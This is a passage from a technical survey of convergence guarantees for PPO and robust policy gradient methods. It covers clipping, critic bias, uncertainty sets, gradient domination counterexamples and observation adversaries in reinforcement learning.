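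The result on clipping seems to contradict Schulman and colleagues, who found that PPO's average score collapsed without clipping or a penalty. In *On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients*, Garg, Zhanson and colleagues (2021) found that PPO without clipping still kept successive policies close in KL divergence at the small learning rates they had tuned. This could reconcile the two results, since clipping may be essential only when the steps are large.

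Garg and colleagues recorded PPO's gradients on eight simulated robot tasks and measured their kurtosis, which is high when a few extreme values dominate. A Gaussian distribution scores about 1.31 on their scale. The gradients from the first step on each batch became more heavy-tailed as training went on. Dividing each gradient by its advantage removed this effect, so the outliers came from the advantage estimates, mainly the negative ones. In later steps on the same batch, the probability ratios made the tails heavier still.

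Gaussian policies, the usual choice for robots, make extreme ratios likely. Suppose the old and new policies have the same mean, but the new policy's standard deviation $\sigma_1$ is larger than the old policy's $\sigma_2$. The probability of a ratio above $t$ then falls roughly as $t^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha=\sigma_1^2/(\sigma_1^2-\sigma_2^2)$. For $\sigma_2=1$ and $\sigma_1=1.5$, $\alpha$ is 1.8, and the ratio has infinite variance. Garg and colleagues replaced PPO's clipping of the ratio, the critic's loss and the gradient with an averaging method that resists outliers. The modified algorithm performed nearly as well as standard PPO, which supports their view that clipping mainly controls outliers.

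*A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) also found gaps between policy gradient algorithms and their theory. Gradient estimates correlated poorly with the true gradient, critics failed to fit the true value function, and PPO's surrogate objective did not match the true reward landscape. The 2026 proofs have to bound these discrepancies, and they do so partly by assumption.

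### Several epochs on one batch

Döring, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO*, treat PPO as ordinary gradient ascent with extra steps that cost no new data. The first step after each round of data collection follows the policy gradient. Later steps follow a surrogate gradient, whose error they bound by

$$\big|\nabla J(\theta)-g(\theta,\theta_{\text{old}})\big|\le R\,|\theta-\theta_{\text{old}}|.$$

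Here $J$ is the expected return, $g$ is the clipped surrogate gradient, $\theta_{\text{old}}$ is the policy parameters used to collect the data, and $R$ is a constant. The extra steps are accurate as long as the parameters stay near $\theta_{\text{old}}$.

With exact gradients, $C$ rounds of data collection and $K$ steps of size $\eta$ in each, the smallest squared gradient along the way is at most

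$$\frac{2\Delta_0}{CK\eta}+\frac{(K-1)(2K-1)}{6}\,(\eta RG)^2,$$

where $\Delta_0$ is the initial shortfall in return and $G$ bounds the surrogate gradient. Going from one step per round to ten divides the first term by ten and adds $28.5\,\eta^2R^2G^2$. This is a good trade when $\eta$ is small, and a bad one when plain gradient ascent already takes steps of the ideal size. With the best choice of $K$, the bound shrinks as $C^{-2/3}$. Plain gradient ascent with the ideal step size achieves $C^{-1}$, but in practice nobody knows that step size.

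For sampled gradients, Döring and colleagues borrow the theory of random reshuffling from supervised learning, where an algorithm goes through the data in a new random order each epoch and uses every sample once. Let $K$ now be the number of epochs, $m$ the number of minibatches in each, $N$ the number of transitions in the batch, and $\epsilon_{\text{clip}}$ the clip range. A simplified form of their bound on the expected squared gradient is

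$$\frac{2\Delta_0}{CKm\eta}+c_1(\eta Km)^2+\frac{c_2\,\eta Km}{\epsilon_{\text{clip}}}+\frac{12\sigma^2}{N}+12H^2G_\pi^2b^2.$$

The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on the problem, $\sigma^2$ measures sampling noise, $H$ is the episode length, $G_\pi$ bounds the gradient of the log-probability of an action, and $b$ bounds the bias of the advantage estimates. With a suitable number of epochs, the first three terms shrink as $1/\sqrt{C}$, but the last two do not shrink with more training. With a fixed batch size and an imperfect critic, PPO is therefore shown to converge only to a region where the gradient is fairly small, and only for the best of the policies at the start of an epoch.

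The last term is less severe than its factor of $H^2$ suggests, because the squared gradient can also be as large as $H^2G_\pi^2A^2$, where $A$ is the largest advantage. The term is informative if the bias is below about 29% of $A$. But this must hold uniformly, which the proof assumes. Döring and colleagues call the assumption undesirable but unavoidable given the current state of deep learning theory.

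The proof also assumes finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards, and log-probabilities whose gradients are bounded and change smoothly with the parameters. It uses plain gradient steps and symmetric clipping, which drops a sample whenever its ratio leaves the clip range. PPO's own rule keeps such a sample if its gradient would move the ratio back toward the range.

While modelling episodes of finite length, Döring and colleagues also found a flaw in GAE. The estimator is meant to be a weighted average of estimates that look one step ahead, two steps ahead and so on, with geometrically shrinking weights. Near the end of an episode, all the weight of the missing longer estimates falls on the longest one available. With $\lambda=0.95$ and ten steps left, that estimate gets a weight of 0.63 instead of 0.03. Rescaling the weights over the available estimates reduces that weight to 0.08.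 On Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, PPO learned substantially faster with rescaling, on average over 20 runs, provided the rescaling used the step at which the episode actually ended.

### Four sources of gradient bias

In PPO, the critic learns while the policy changes, and each affects the other's errors. Su, Liu and colleagues (2026) analyse the two together, with PPO's asymmetric clipping rule, in *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping*. They split the gap between the average update and the true gradient into four parts.

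| Source of bias | Bound on its expected square |
|---|---|
| Batch | $R_{\max}^2G_\pi^2A_{\max}^2\min(4,\,S/B)$ |
| Clipping | $2G_\pi^2A_{\max}^2\,\kappa\,(1+1/\epsilon_{\text{clip}})^2$ |
| Trajectory | $2G_\pi^2A_{\max}^2\,\kappa\,(1+\sqrt{H})^2$ |
| Advantage | $G_\pi^2L_V^2\,\tilde C^2\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta]$ |

In these bounds, $R_{\max}$ limits the probability ratio, $A_{\max}$ limits the advantage estimates, and $\kappa$ limits the average KL divergence between the policy that gathered the data and the current one.

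The batch term arises because the code averages over $B$ sampled trajectories instead of all $S$ possible ones. Standard sampling bounds do not apply, since the policy and critic have already adapted to the same batch. Su and colleagues therefore bound the error for every possible policy and critic at once. This bound grows with $S$, which can exceed a million with only two actions and 20 steps. For a finite set of states and a critic that stores one number per state, they replace $S$ with a quantity that depends on the number of states and actions.

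Clipping introduces bias by discarding part of the gradient. The KL limit $\kappa$ restricts how often this happens, because the probability that a ratio reaches the edge of the clip range is at most $\sqrt{2\kappa}/\epsilon_{\text{clip}}$. With $\epsilon_{\text{clip}}=0.2$, this bound is 71% at $\kappa=0.01$ and 10% at $\kappa=0.0002$. Narrowing the clip range raises the bound but does not necessarily increase the actual bias.

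The trajectory term arises because each ratio corrects the probability of only one action. The states the agent visited before that action and the rewards it collected afterwards still reflect the old policy, and this mismatch can accumulate over the episode.

The advantage term comes from the critic's errors. $\Delta$ is the squared distance between the critic's parameters and the best ones for the current policy, and $L_V$ is how fast the critic's predictions change with its parameters. An error in the predicted value of the current state cancels on average because it affects all actions there equally. Errors at later states remain, with a weight $\tilde C$ that is about 0.83 for long episodes with $\gamma=0.99$ and $\lambda=0.95$. At $\lambda=1$ the weight is zero, so the term disappears.

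Su and colleagues then bound the squared gradient, averaged over all updates, together with the critic's average error. Feedback between policy and critic multiplies the bound by $1/(1-\rho)$, where $\rho$ grows with the square of the ratio between the policy's step size and the critic's. The proof needs $\rho<1$, so in general the critic must learn fast enough relative to the policy. If the step sizes and $\kappa$ shrink at suitable rates and the batches grow, both averages fall as $T^{-2/5}$ after $T$ updates. Halving the bound takes about 5.7 times as many updates and 11 times as many trajectories.

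The theorem describes how the errors scale, but its constants make it far too loose to certify a robot's training run. With 1,000-step episodes and a clip range of 0.2, clipping and trajectory bias together add about $35{,}000\,\kappa\,G_\pi^2A_{\max}^2$ to the final bound, nearly all of it from trajectory bias. If the true advantages also stay within $A_{\max}$, the squared gradient can never exceed $G_\pi^2A_{\max}^2$, so the bound is informative only for $\kappa$ below about 0.00003.

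This theorem's assumptions exclude several common practices. The KL limit must hold for the true average over states, whereas PPO code checks an estimate from the batch. Su and colleagues provide a stopping rule that certifies that the true average meets the limit. The critic must be able to represent the true value function exactly, and it must learn from observed returns without using its own predictions as targets. The proof also excludes advantage normalisation and requires every action to keep a minimum probability. A Gaussian policy over continuous actions has no such minimum, and its probability ratios and log-probability gradients are unbounded. Neither this theorem nor the one by Döring and colleagues therefore covers Gaussian policies, which are the usual choice for simulated robots.

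### Clipping as a limit on sampling error

Both theorems end with a small gradient, which does not imply a good policy. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, show how bad the gap can be. They study reinforcement learning applied to a pretrained language model, in a setting with a single decision: the state is a prompt, and the action is a complete response. They measure a policy's coverage of the best responses by

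$$\mathcal C_\pi=\mathbb E_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi(\mathcal Y^*_x|x)}\right],$$

the average number of attempts the policy needs to produce a best response, where $\mathcal Y^*_x$ is the set of best responses to prompt $x$. Lower numbers are better.

In one constructed problem, the initial policy needs at most six attempts on average. Even with exact gradients and a separate parameter for each response, REINFORCE first moves probability towards responses that are good but not best. Expected reward rises throughout, but the probability of the best response becomes tiny, and so does the gradient that would raise it again. Getting within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum expected reward takes a number of steps exponential in $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so reducing $\varepsilon$ from 0.01 to 0.0025 doubles the exponent. A penalty on the KL divergence from the initial policy does not prevent this, because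 the penalty has to be weak enough to let the policy improve.

The remedy is to penalise divergence from the most recent policy $\pi_t$ and to update that reference after each round. Each round's target policy is then close to $\pi_t$ and proportional to $\pi_t(y|x)\,e^{\eta r(x,y)}$, where a smaller $\eta$ means a stronger penalty. If training gets close enough to each target, the policy keeps its coverage and the return approaches the optimum. Unlike the previous two results, this one shows convergence to a near-optimal policy, but only for one-step problems.

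PPO-Lite adds clipping to this scheme. In each round it collects $N$ prompt–response pairs and looks for a policy that nearly maximises the clipped, penalised objective on them. Huang and colleagues show that it reaches a shortfall of $\varepsilon$ with a number of samples proportional, up to logarithmic factors, to

$$\frac{\mathcal C_{\text{base}}\,R_{\max}^3\,\big(\log|\Pi|+\log(1/\delta)\big)}{\varepsilon^3}.$$

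$R_{\max}$ is now the largest absolute reward, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies under consideration, $\mathcal C_{\text{base}}$ is the coverage of the initial policy, and $\delta$ is the allowed failure probability.

Clipping limits how much a rare response can distort the batch estimate. Suppose a response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.001 under the old policy and 0.05 under a candidate policy. It contributes 0.05 to the candidate's expected reward. In a batch of 100 responses it appears about 10% of the time, and because the ratio of the two probabilities is 50, one appearance adds $50/100=0.5$ to the estimate, ten times too much. A learner that maximises the batch estimate would favour policies whose estimates were inflated by chance. If clipping caps the ratio at 7.4, one appearance adds only 0.074. The batch size that PPO-Lite needs therefore depends on the clip limits chosen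 in advance, however large the ratios become.

Clipping could also move the optimum. Huang and colleagues avoid this by making the clip range just wide enough to contain every possible ratio between the target and reference policies. The clipped objective is never above the unclipped one, and the two are equal at the target, so the target still maximizes the clipped objective. With their choice of $\eta=1/R_{\max}$, the range runs from 0.14 to 7.4, much wider than PPO's usual 0.8 to 1.2. Lowering the upper limit to 1.2 would require both a stronger penalty and more rounds, each by a factor of about 11.

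PPO-Lite's guarantee does not cover how the clipped objective is maximised, which Huang and colleagues leave to an unspecified optimiser. They analyse gradient steps for policies that are linear in fixed features, but there the penalty already keeps the ratios small, so clipping with comparable limits never takes effect. Their proof is therefore complete only where clipping is inactive, and covers just the statistical side where clipping matters. The statistical account fits measurements by Garg and colleagues, who also found that clipping mainly offsets extreme values.

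### Coverage feature by feature

| Feature of the code | Which 2026 proof covers it | With the strongest observation adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled advantages | Su and colleagues; Döring and colleagues assume a bound on their bias | No: the advantages change with the adversary |
| Learned critic | Su and colleagues, if it learns from observed returns | No: it may see altered observations |
| Several epochs per batch | Döring and colleagues; Su and colleagues | No: the adversary may change between steps |
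| Clipping | Su and colleagues; a symmetric version in Döring and colleagues; sampling error only in Huang and colleagues | No |
| Stopping at a KL limit | Su and colleagues, with a certified rule | No: the limit would have to cover altered observations |
| Advantage normalisation | None | No |
| Adam | None; PPO-Lite permits it if it reaches the required accuracy | No |
| Running observation scaling | None | No: it also changes the size of the error |
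| Truncated episodes | In part: Su and colleagues and Döring and colleagues treat the episode length as part of the problem | No |
| Gaussian policies | None | No |

### Adding an observation adversary

The first two proofs can also cover an adversary that never changes. For a fixed map $\nu$ from states to false observations, the agent's behaviour $\pi_\theta(\cdot|\nu(s))$ is another parameterised policy in the original process, and its log-probabilities obey the same bounds as before. If training includes the adversary and the advantage estimates are equally accurate, the theorem of Döring and colleagues applies with $J$ replaced by the return under $\nu$. The theorem of Su and colleagues also applies if the critic sees the true state and still meets their conditions. The result is a policy whose return under that adversary has a small gradient, but a different adversary may still defeat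 it.

The strongest adversary changes with the policy. The natural replacement for $J$ is the worst-case return $J_{\text{wc}}(\theta)=\min_\nu J(\theta,\nu)$, and this breaks an assumption both proofs need, that the gradient changes smoothly. Take the one-decision problem with two swappable states, where $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities of action 1 on seeing state 1 and state 2. If the agent is equally likely to start in either state, the worst-case return is

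$$J_{\text{wc}}=\tfrac12\big(1-|p-q|\big).$$

Every policy with $p=q$ is optimal, and the worst-case return has a kink at each one. With $p$ and $q$ as the parameters, the gradient has length 0.71 at every other policy, however close to optimal. A theorem that the gradient becomes small would therefore be false here, even though gradient ascent with shrinking steps approaches the best worst-case return. A proof would have to measure progress another way, as proofs in non-smooth optimisation do.

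Reusing a batch adds to the problem. If $p$ moves from 0.51 to 0.49 while $q$ stays at 0.50, the strongest adversary switches and the gradient reverses direction, changing by 1.41 although the parameters have moved by only 0.02. Döring and colleagues bound the surrogate's error in proportion to the distance moved, but their bound can hold with a useful constant only between such switches.

The critic fails for a different reason if it receives the altered observation. Suppose the policy always takes action 1, and the adversary makes both states look like state 1. The true values are 1 and 0, but the critic gets the same input for both, so its best prediction is 0.5. Su and colleagues require a network that can represent the true values, and no network can do so here. One partial remedy is to use a simulator to give the critic the true state during training. The worst-case value that the critic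 must then track is continuous in the policy, even where its gradient jumps. Another is to set $\lambda=1$, which removes the critic's errors from the average update but makes the estimates noisier.

Some robust training methods collect data without an adversary and introduce one only when computing the loss. The KL limit would then have to cover the difference between the policy's behaviour at true and false observations, which exists before the first update and does not shrink with the step size. If an observation error changes the probabilities of two actions from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.5 each, the KL divergence is 0.02, hundreds of times the level at which the bound becomes informative for 1,000-step episodes. An agent under attack may also reach states missing from the clean data, and reweighting that data cannot supply their rewards.

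In PPO-Lite's one-step setting, the need for clean data is less of a problem. The adversary cannot change which prompts arrive, and a single ratio between the response's probabilities under the altered and original prompts fully corrects for the attack. The bound on sampling error could therefore carry over, with a larger batch to allow for all possible adversaries. The convergence argument could not, because its target for each round favours the responses with the highest reward for the true prompt, and a policy given the same altered prompt for two different true prompts cannot favour a different response for each.

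## Global guarantees when the adversary controls the dynamics

Policy gradient methods have their strongest worst-case guarantees against an adversary that changes how the environment responds but does not corrupt the agent's observations. The worst-case return is still not smooth, because the worst transition model can change with the policy. For some sets of models, though, a policy is optimal if the gradient there is zero.

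### Robust decision processes

A robust Markov decision process replaces the single transition model with an uncertainty set $\mathcal P$. The agent looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P\in\mathcal P}\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mu}\big[V^{\pi,P}(s)\big],$$

where $V^{\pi,P}$ is the policy's value under model $P$ and $\mu$ is the distribution of starting states.

The difficulty of obtaining global guarantees depends mainly on whether the adversary's choice in one state restricts its choices in others. If it does not, the set of transition models available to the adversary is rectangular. Under $(s,a)$-rectangularity, the adversary picks the next-state distribution separately for each state and action. Under $s$-rectangularity, it picks separately for each state, but before it sees the action.

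Suppose the adversary decides which of two doors hides a prize worth 1. If it must decide before the agent acts, an agent that flips a coin earns 0.5 on average. If it may choose separately for each action, as $(s,a)$-rectangular sets allow, it can make both doors worthless, and the agent earns nothing even if it flips a coin. Policies trained against these sets therefore tend to be more cautious.

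Real uncertainty is often not rectangular. If a robot's leg may be up to 20% heavier than in the simulator, one unknown number determines the transitions in every posture. A rectangular set that contains all these models also contains models in which the leg is heavier in one posture than in the next. Planning for those additional models lowers reward without protecting against anything that could happen.

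### Contamination as a shorter horizon

Wang and Zou, in *Policy Gradient Method For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, study one simple $(s,a)$-rectangular set, called $R$-contamination. At each step the environment follows a nominal model with probability $1-R$ and does whatever the adversary likes with probability $R$. The adversary's best choice is to send the agent to the state with the lowest value, so the discounted value of what follows an action is

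$$\gamma\Big[(1-R)\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}V(s')+R\min_{s''}V(s'')\Big].$$

With $\gamma=0.9$, $R=0.1$, an expected next value of 10 and a lowest value of 2, the discounted next value under the adversary is $0.9\times(9+0.2)=8.28$. Without the adversary, it would be 9.

Wang, Ho and Petrik (2023), in *Policy Gradient in Robust MDPs with Global Convergence Guarantee*, show that this problem is equivalent to an ordinary decision process with a smaller discount factor. Write $W^\pi$ for the policy's value under the nominal model with discount $\gamma(1-R)$. Solving the equation for the worst-case value gives

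$$V^{\pi}(s)=W^{\pi}(s)+\frac{\gamma R}{1-\gamma}\min_{s''}W^{\pi}(s'').$$

Some policy has the highest $W$ from every state. It therefore also has the highest minimum, and so the highest worst-case return from every state. Such a policy may not exist when the adversary controls observations instead.

At $\gamma=0.99$, 1% contamination lowers the discount factor to about 0.98 and shortens the effective horizon from 100 steps to about 50. Training PPO with a lower discount factor already targets this kind of robustness, whether or not that is the intent.

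### The robust gradient

The formula for $V^\pi$ also explains the gradient that Wang and Zou derive. This gradient is the sum of two ordinary policy gradients, both with the reduced discount. One starts from the usual initial states, and the other, with weight $\gamma R/(1-\gamma)$, starts from the state with the lowest value. At $\gamma=0.9$ and $R=0.1$, that weight is 0.9. When two states tie for the lowest value, the return has a kink, and the same formula gives a subgradient.

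The second term matters more for a neural network than the equivalence implies, because a policy with shared parameters may be unable to do well from both the usual starting states and the worst one. Lowering the discount factor alone does not account for this conflict.

With a separate parameter for each action probability, Wang and Zou prove gradient domination. In terms of rewards,

$$J^*-J(\pi)\le\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)\,\mu_{\min}}\ \max_{\pi'}\ \langle \pi'-\pi,\ g\rangle,$$

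where $J$ is the worst-case return, $J^*$ its highest value, $g$ the subgradient and $\mu_{\min}$ the smallest starting probability of any state. The maximum on the right is the largest first-order gain available from moving towards another policy. If it is zero, the policy is optimal.

The guarantee depends heavily on coverage. With 1,000 equally likely starting states and $\gamma=0.9$, the constant is 10,000, so a remaining first-order gain of 0.001 is compatible with a shortfall of 10, the whole range of possible returns.

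To obtain a convergence rate, Wang and Zou smooth out the kinks by replacing the lowest value with $-\frac1\sigma\ln\sum_s e^{-\sigma V(s)}$. For two states tied at 2 with $\sigma=10$, this gives 1.93 instead of 2. A larger $\sigma$ is more accurate but makes the gradient change faster, so the steps must be smaller. With the best choice of $\sigma$, the method gets within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum in a number of steps proportional to $\varepsilon^{-3}$, compared with $\varepsilon^{-2}$ for the ordinary method that Agarwal and colleagues analysed.

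These guarantees assume exact gradients. Wang and Zou also give an actor-critic version that needs samples only from the nominal model, because the algorithm can use the lowest of the critic's value estimates. This version needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-7}$ samples, so halving the error takes 128 times as many. It must also compare all states to find the worst one, which is hard for a robot with continuous states, and then restart from that state, which is impossible for a robot outside the simulator.

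In their tests on small random problems and a simulated taxi, the robust method had a higher worst-case return than ordinary policy gradient whenever $R$ was positive. They did not compare it with an ordinary method that uses the reduced discount factor, so it is unclear how much the robust method's other changes help.

### An inner loop for the adversary

Other uncertainty sets have no such shortcut, so the algorithm has to search for the worst model. Wang, Ho and Petrik's double-loop robust policy gradient (DRPG) does this in an inner loop, which finds a model whose return under the current policy $\pi_t$ is within a tolerance $\epsilon_t$ of the lowest possible. The outer loop then takes one gradient step against that model and projects the result back onto valid action probabilities, separately in each state.

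The tolerance starts loose, so that early updates take little computation, and shrinks by at least a factor of $\gamma$ per update. A fixed, loose tolerance could make the policy cycle. Wang, Ho and Petrik claim that DRPG gets within $\varepsilon$ of the best worst-case return after on the order of $\varepsilon^{-4}$ updates.

That count excludes the work in the gradient-based inner loop, which needs at most a constant times $\epsilon_t^{-2}$ steps to reach tolerance $\epsilon_t$. At $\gamma=0.9$, 100 policy updates tighten the tolerance by a factor of about 38,000, and the bound on inner steps grows by a factor of 1.4 billion. Robust value iteration, which repeatedly applies a worst-case Bellman update, scales much better. Each sweep reduces the error by a factor of $\gamma$, so each policy update needs only about one more sweep than the last. However, these sweeps require a rectangular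 set and a known model.

For norm balls around a nominal model, Kumar, Derman and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes*, avoid searching for the worst model by writing it down explicitly. They estimate that a DRPG gradient update takes $S^4A^3\varepsilon^{-4}$ times as much computation as an ordinary one, for $S$ states and $A$ actions. With 100 states and 5 actions, that factor exceeds ten billion even without the $\varepsilon^{-4}$ term for accuracy.

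### Where gradient domination fails

Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs*, disprove the claim that DRPG's guarantee covers every closed and bounded uncertainty set, rectangular or not, given a working inner loop. The original proof bounds the policy's shortfall, which is at least zero, by a quantity that is never positive, so the argument works only if the policy is already optimal.

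Their counterexample has three states, two actions and two possible models, and the agent tries to minimize cost. One state is expensive because leaving it costs 1. The model determines which of the other two states is safe and which is dangerous. Action 2 keeps the agent in the safe state, but in the dangerous state it leads to the expensive one. Action 1 always takes the agent to the dangerous state or keeps it there.

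"Always action 1" has a worst-case cost of 0.1, which comes only from episodes that start in the expensive state. "Always action 2" has a worst-case cost of 0.505, but small changes to it increase that cost. If the agent takes action 1 with probability 0.01 in one of the two ordinary states, its cost falls by about 0.0004 under the model in which that state is dangerous. Under the other model, the agent sometimes moves from the safe state to the dangerous one, and its cost rises by about 0.07, so the adversary picks that model. Subgradient descent with small steps, started at "always action 2", never gets far from it.

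No algorithm can solve the general problem efficiently unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem showed in 2013 that even evaluating one policy is NP-hard when the uncertainty set is not rectangular. Kitamura and colleagues show that finding a good policy can be hard even when evaluating one is easy. With a finite list of models, we can evaluate a policy by trying each model in turn, but at $\gamma=0.9$ it is still NP-hard to get within about 3.6 of the optimum, on a scale from 0 to 10.

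They also find that gradient domination is restored if each policy has a unique worst transition model, or if one of its worst models is the worst for every action at once. Either condition prevents the conflict in the example, where two worst-case models required opposite changes.

| What the adversary controls | Gradient domination |
|---|---|
| Transitions, separately for each state and action | Holds |
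| Transitions built from shared factors, each chosen separately ($r$-rectangular) | Holds |
| Costs only, with known transitions | Holds |
| Transitions, with a penalty that makes the worst model unique | Holds |
| Transitions, separately for each state but before the action ($s$-rectangular) | Open |
| One model from a finite list, for the whole process | Fails |

The contamination result and the $\varepsilon^{-4}$ rate for the first two rows therefore hold if the subgradients are exact. The constant in Kitamura and colleagues' bound on the number of updates grows as $(1-\gamma)^{-18}$, so raising $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the bound by $10^{18}$. A global guarantee remains unproved for the $s$-rectangular case, for which Wang, Ho and Petrik designed DRPG, although dynamic programming solves this case efficiently. Kitamura and colleagues conjecture that gradient domination also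 holds in the $s$-rectangular case.

### Mirror descent and softmax policies

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Gradient for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, keep the inner loop but replace the projected gradient step with mirror descent, which lets them choose how to measure the distance between policies. With the KL divergence and a separate parameter for each action probability, the update is

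$$\pi_{t+1}(a|s)\ \propto\ \pi_t(a|s)\,e^{\alpha_t Q^{\pi_t,P_t}(s,a)},$$

where $P_t$ is the model that the inner loop found and $\alpha_t$ is the step size. The target policy in PPO-Lite has the same form, with the reward in place of the worst-case Q-value.

They claim that this method, DRPMD, needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ updates for general uncertainty sets, with either direct or softmax parameterisation, and only on the order of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ for $s$-rectangular sets with direct parameterisation. Softmax turns unrestricted scores into probabilities, as the output layer of a PPO network with discrete actions does.

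The general claim conflicts with the hardness result, as the two-door example shows. The theorem for direct parameterisation requires each step size to be at least $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the previous one, so at $\gamma=0.9$ the steps grow at least tenfold each time. Suppose distance is measured by squared difference and the agent starts by always picking the first door. The adversary puts the prize behind the second door, and a large step makes the agent always pick that one. The adversary then moves the prize back. The agent keeps switching doors forever and earns 0 each time, while choosing by coin flip would earn 0.5 on average.

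This set is $s$-rectangular, so assuming $s$-rectangularity does not make the theorem true. A proof of the logarithmic rate would need a step rule that avoids this cycle. Shrinking the steps would bring the agent close to the coin flip, but DRPMD would lose the speed that makes it attractive.

### Sets that are not rectangular

One response to the hardness results is to accept an approximate adversary. *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (Li, Kuhn and Sutter, 2023) offers an efficient inner method whose error grows with a measure of how far the uncertainty set is from rectangular. It also offers a slower method, projected Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to the adversary's gradient steps to help the adversary escape local optima. *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adapts the noisy method to the critic of an actor-critic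 algorithm and proves convergence, in expectation, to the worst model.

Both noisy methods solve only the inner problem, and they can take impractically long because evaluation is NP-hard. Even with a perfect inner loop, the outer loop can get stuck, as the three-state example shows. This counterexample undermines Li, Kuhn and Sutter's claim of global optimality for the whole scheme, among others.

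For policies with general parameters, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, prove convergence only to a first-order stationary policy, at a rate of $1/\sqrt K$ after $K$ iterations. Their adversary changes the objective but not the dynamics. They assume that the adversary's problem is strongly concave, which makes its best response unique and removes the kinks from the worst-case objective. The global guarantee is lost because of the general parameters. With one parameter per action probability, such a guarantee would still be possible if only the costs were uncertain.

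### Samples, networks and single loops

Several methods relax one assumption of the double-loop theory and keep the others. *A Single-Loop Robust Policy Gradient Method for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) updates the policy and adversary together instead of solving the inner problem at every step. It claims global convergence at the $\varepsilon^{-4}$ rate, but leaves noisy gradients and function approximation to future work.

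*Efficient Q-Learning and Actor-Critic Methods for Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives an actor-critic algorithm with finite-sample guarantees for the long-run average reward. The analysis relies on a contraction property of the robust Bellman operator and on critic estimates that converge uniformly over all policies.

*Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2025) drops the assumption that the agent can freely choose its starting state. The agent learns by acting in the nominal environment. Its regret is the sum, over all episodes, of the gap between the best possible worst-case value and that of the policy it used, so every fragile policy it tries adds to its regret. The uncertainty is still in the transitions.

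*DR-SAC* (2025) comes closest to the algorithms people use in practice. It is a robust version of soft actor-critic, a widely used method that rewards the policy for staying random. The convergence proof assumes a finite set of actions to keep the policy's entropy bounded, but the practical algorithm uses continuous actions. Ordinary soft actor-critic has the same gap.

PPO on a simulated robot lacks nearly every property that the provable methods' proofs rely on. One network determines the robot's behaviour in all states, so PPO cannot adjust one action probability alone. Episodes start from a narrow range of postures, which makes $\mu_{\min}$ zero or close to it. PPO never searches for a worst-case model, and uncertainty about a physical parameter such as a leg's weight links the transitions in all states. Adding an inner loop that searches for damaging values of a few physical parameters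 might well make the policy more robust, but the gradient domination theorems still would not apply.

### One observation for several states

An observation adversary also chooses separately at each true state, so a single adversary can be the worst from every state, but the agent can no longer choose this way. In a robust decision process, the agent sees the true state and can change its action there without changing its behaviour elsewhere. Proofs of gradient domination rely on this. If a policy is suboptimal, some state has a better action, and the gradient reflects the gain because the starting distribution covers that state. Under an observation adversary, changing the response to one observation affects every true state that the adversary can make look like that observation.

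A task with at most two steps shows the effect. In state A, action 1 leads to state B and action 2 to state C, without reward. Action 1 earns 1 in B, and action 2 earns 0.6 in C. The other actions in B and C earn nothing, and the episode ends after any action in either state. The agent is equally likely to start in any of the three states. If it sees the true state and always takes action 2, it earns 0.4 on average, and the gradient favours action 1 in B. Once the agent takes action 1 in B, action 1 becomes the better choice in A as well.

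If the adversary can now show any of the three states in place of any other, "always action 2" still earns 0.4 and "always action 1" earns 0.67, but a small step from "always action 2" towards "always action 1" reduces the return. An agent that takes action 1 with probability 0.1 whatever it sees gains 0.10 when it starts in B but loses 0.06 in C and 0.10 in A, so its average return falls to 0.38. Treating the observations differently does not help, because the adversary then shows whichever one does the most harm. "Always action 2" is therefore a local maximum of the worst-case return, and gradient ascent that starts there stays there, even though the starting distribution covers every state.

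## Training a policy against the strongest observation adversary

In that three-state task, the Bellman optimal policy fails under attack, so natural and worst-case return conflict whatever the training method. The *Tension* paper by Li and colleagues examines whether training can also go wrong when one policy maximises both. It uses their ISA-MDP, a restricted problem where the Bellman optimal policy is also the optimal robust policy. Standard policy optimisation (SPO) maximises natural return, while adversarially robust policy optimisation (ARPO) solves $\max_\theta\min_\nu V^{\pi_\theta\circ\nu}$, maximising return against the strongest adversary. Since both have the same optimal policy here, any difference between the policies they reach must come from training.

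### The adversary's gradient

Li and colleagues give the adversary one adjustable error $\vartheta_s$ per state, so that the agent in state $s$ sees $s+\vartheta_s$. The gradient of the return with respect to the error at state $s_i$ is

$$\nabla_{\vartheta_{s_i}}V^{\pi\circ\nu}=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^{\pi\circ\nu}}\Big[Q^{\pi\circ\nu}(s,a)\,\nabla_{\vartheta_s}\log\pi(a|s+\vartheta_s)\,\mathbb{1}(s=s_i)\Big],$$

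where $d^{\pi\circ\nu}$ is the visitation distribution under attack. This is the policy gradient theorem with the derivative taken with respect to the observation instead of the policy's parameters. The adversary steps against the gradient and clips the result to the permitted set.

A robot almost never returns to exactly the same state, so the estimate for each state usually comes from a single action. Suppose the policy chooses with equal probability between actions worth 3 and 1, and the observation shifts the difference between their scores. Sampling the first action gives a gradient estimate of 1.5, and sampling the second gives $-0.5$. The average is 0.5, which is positive, so the adversary should make the first action less likely. But the algorithm that Li and colleagues analyse keeps only the sign of each estimate. The two signs are equally likely, so in this case the adversary's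 steps average to zero.

### Convergence to a stationary policy

For ARPO with $K$ policy updates and a suitable step size, Li and colleagues bound the squared gradient of the worst-case return, averaged over the updates, by

$$4\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\Delta L}{K}}+\frac{2L_{\theta\vartheta}^2\,\delta}{\mu}.$$

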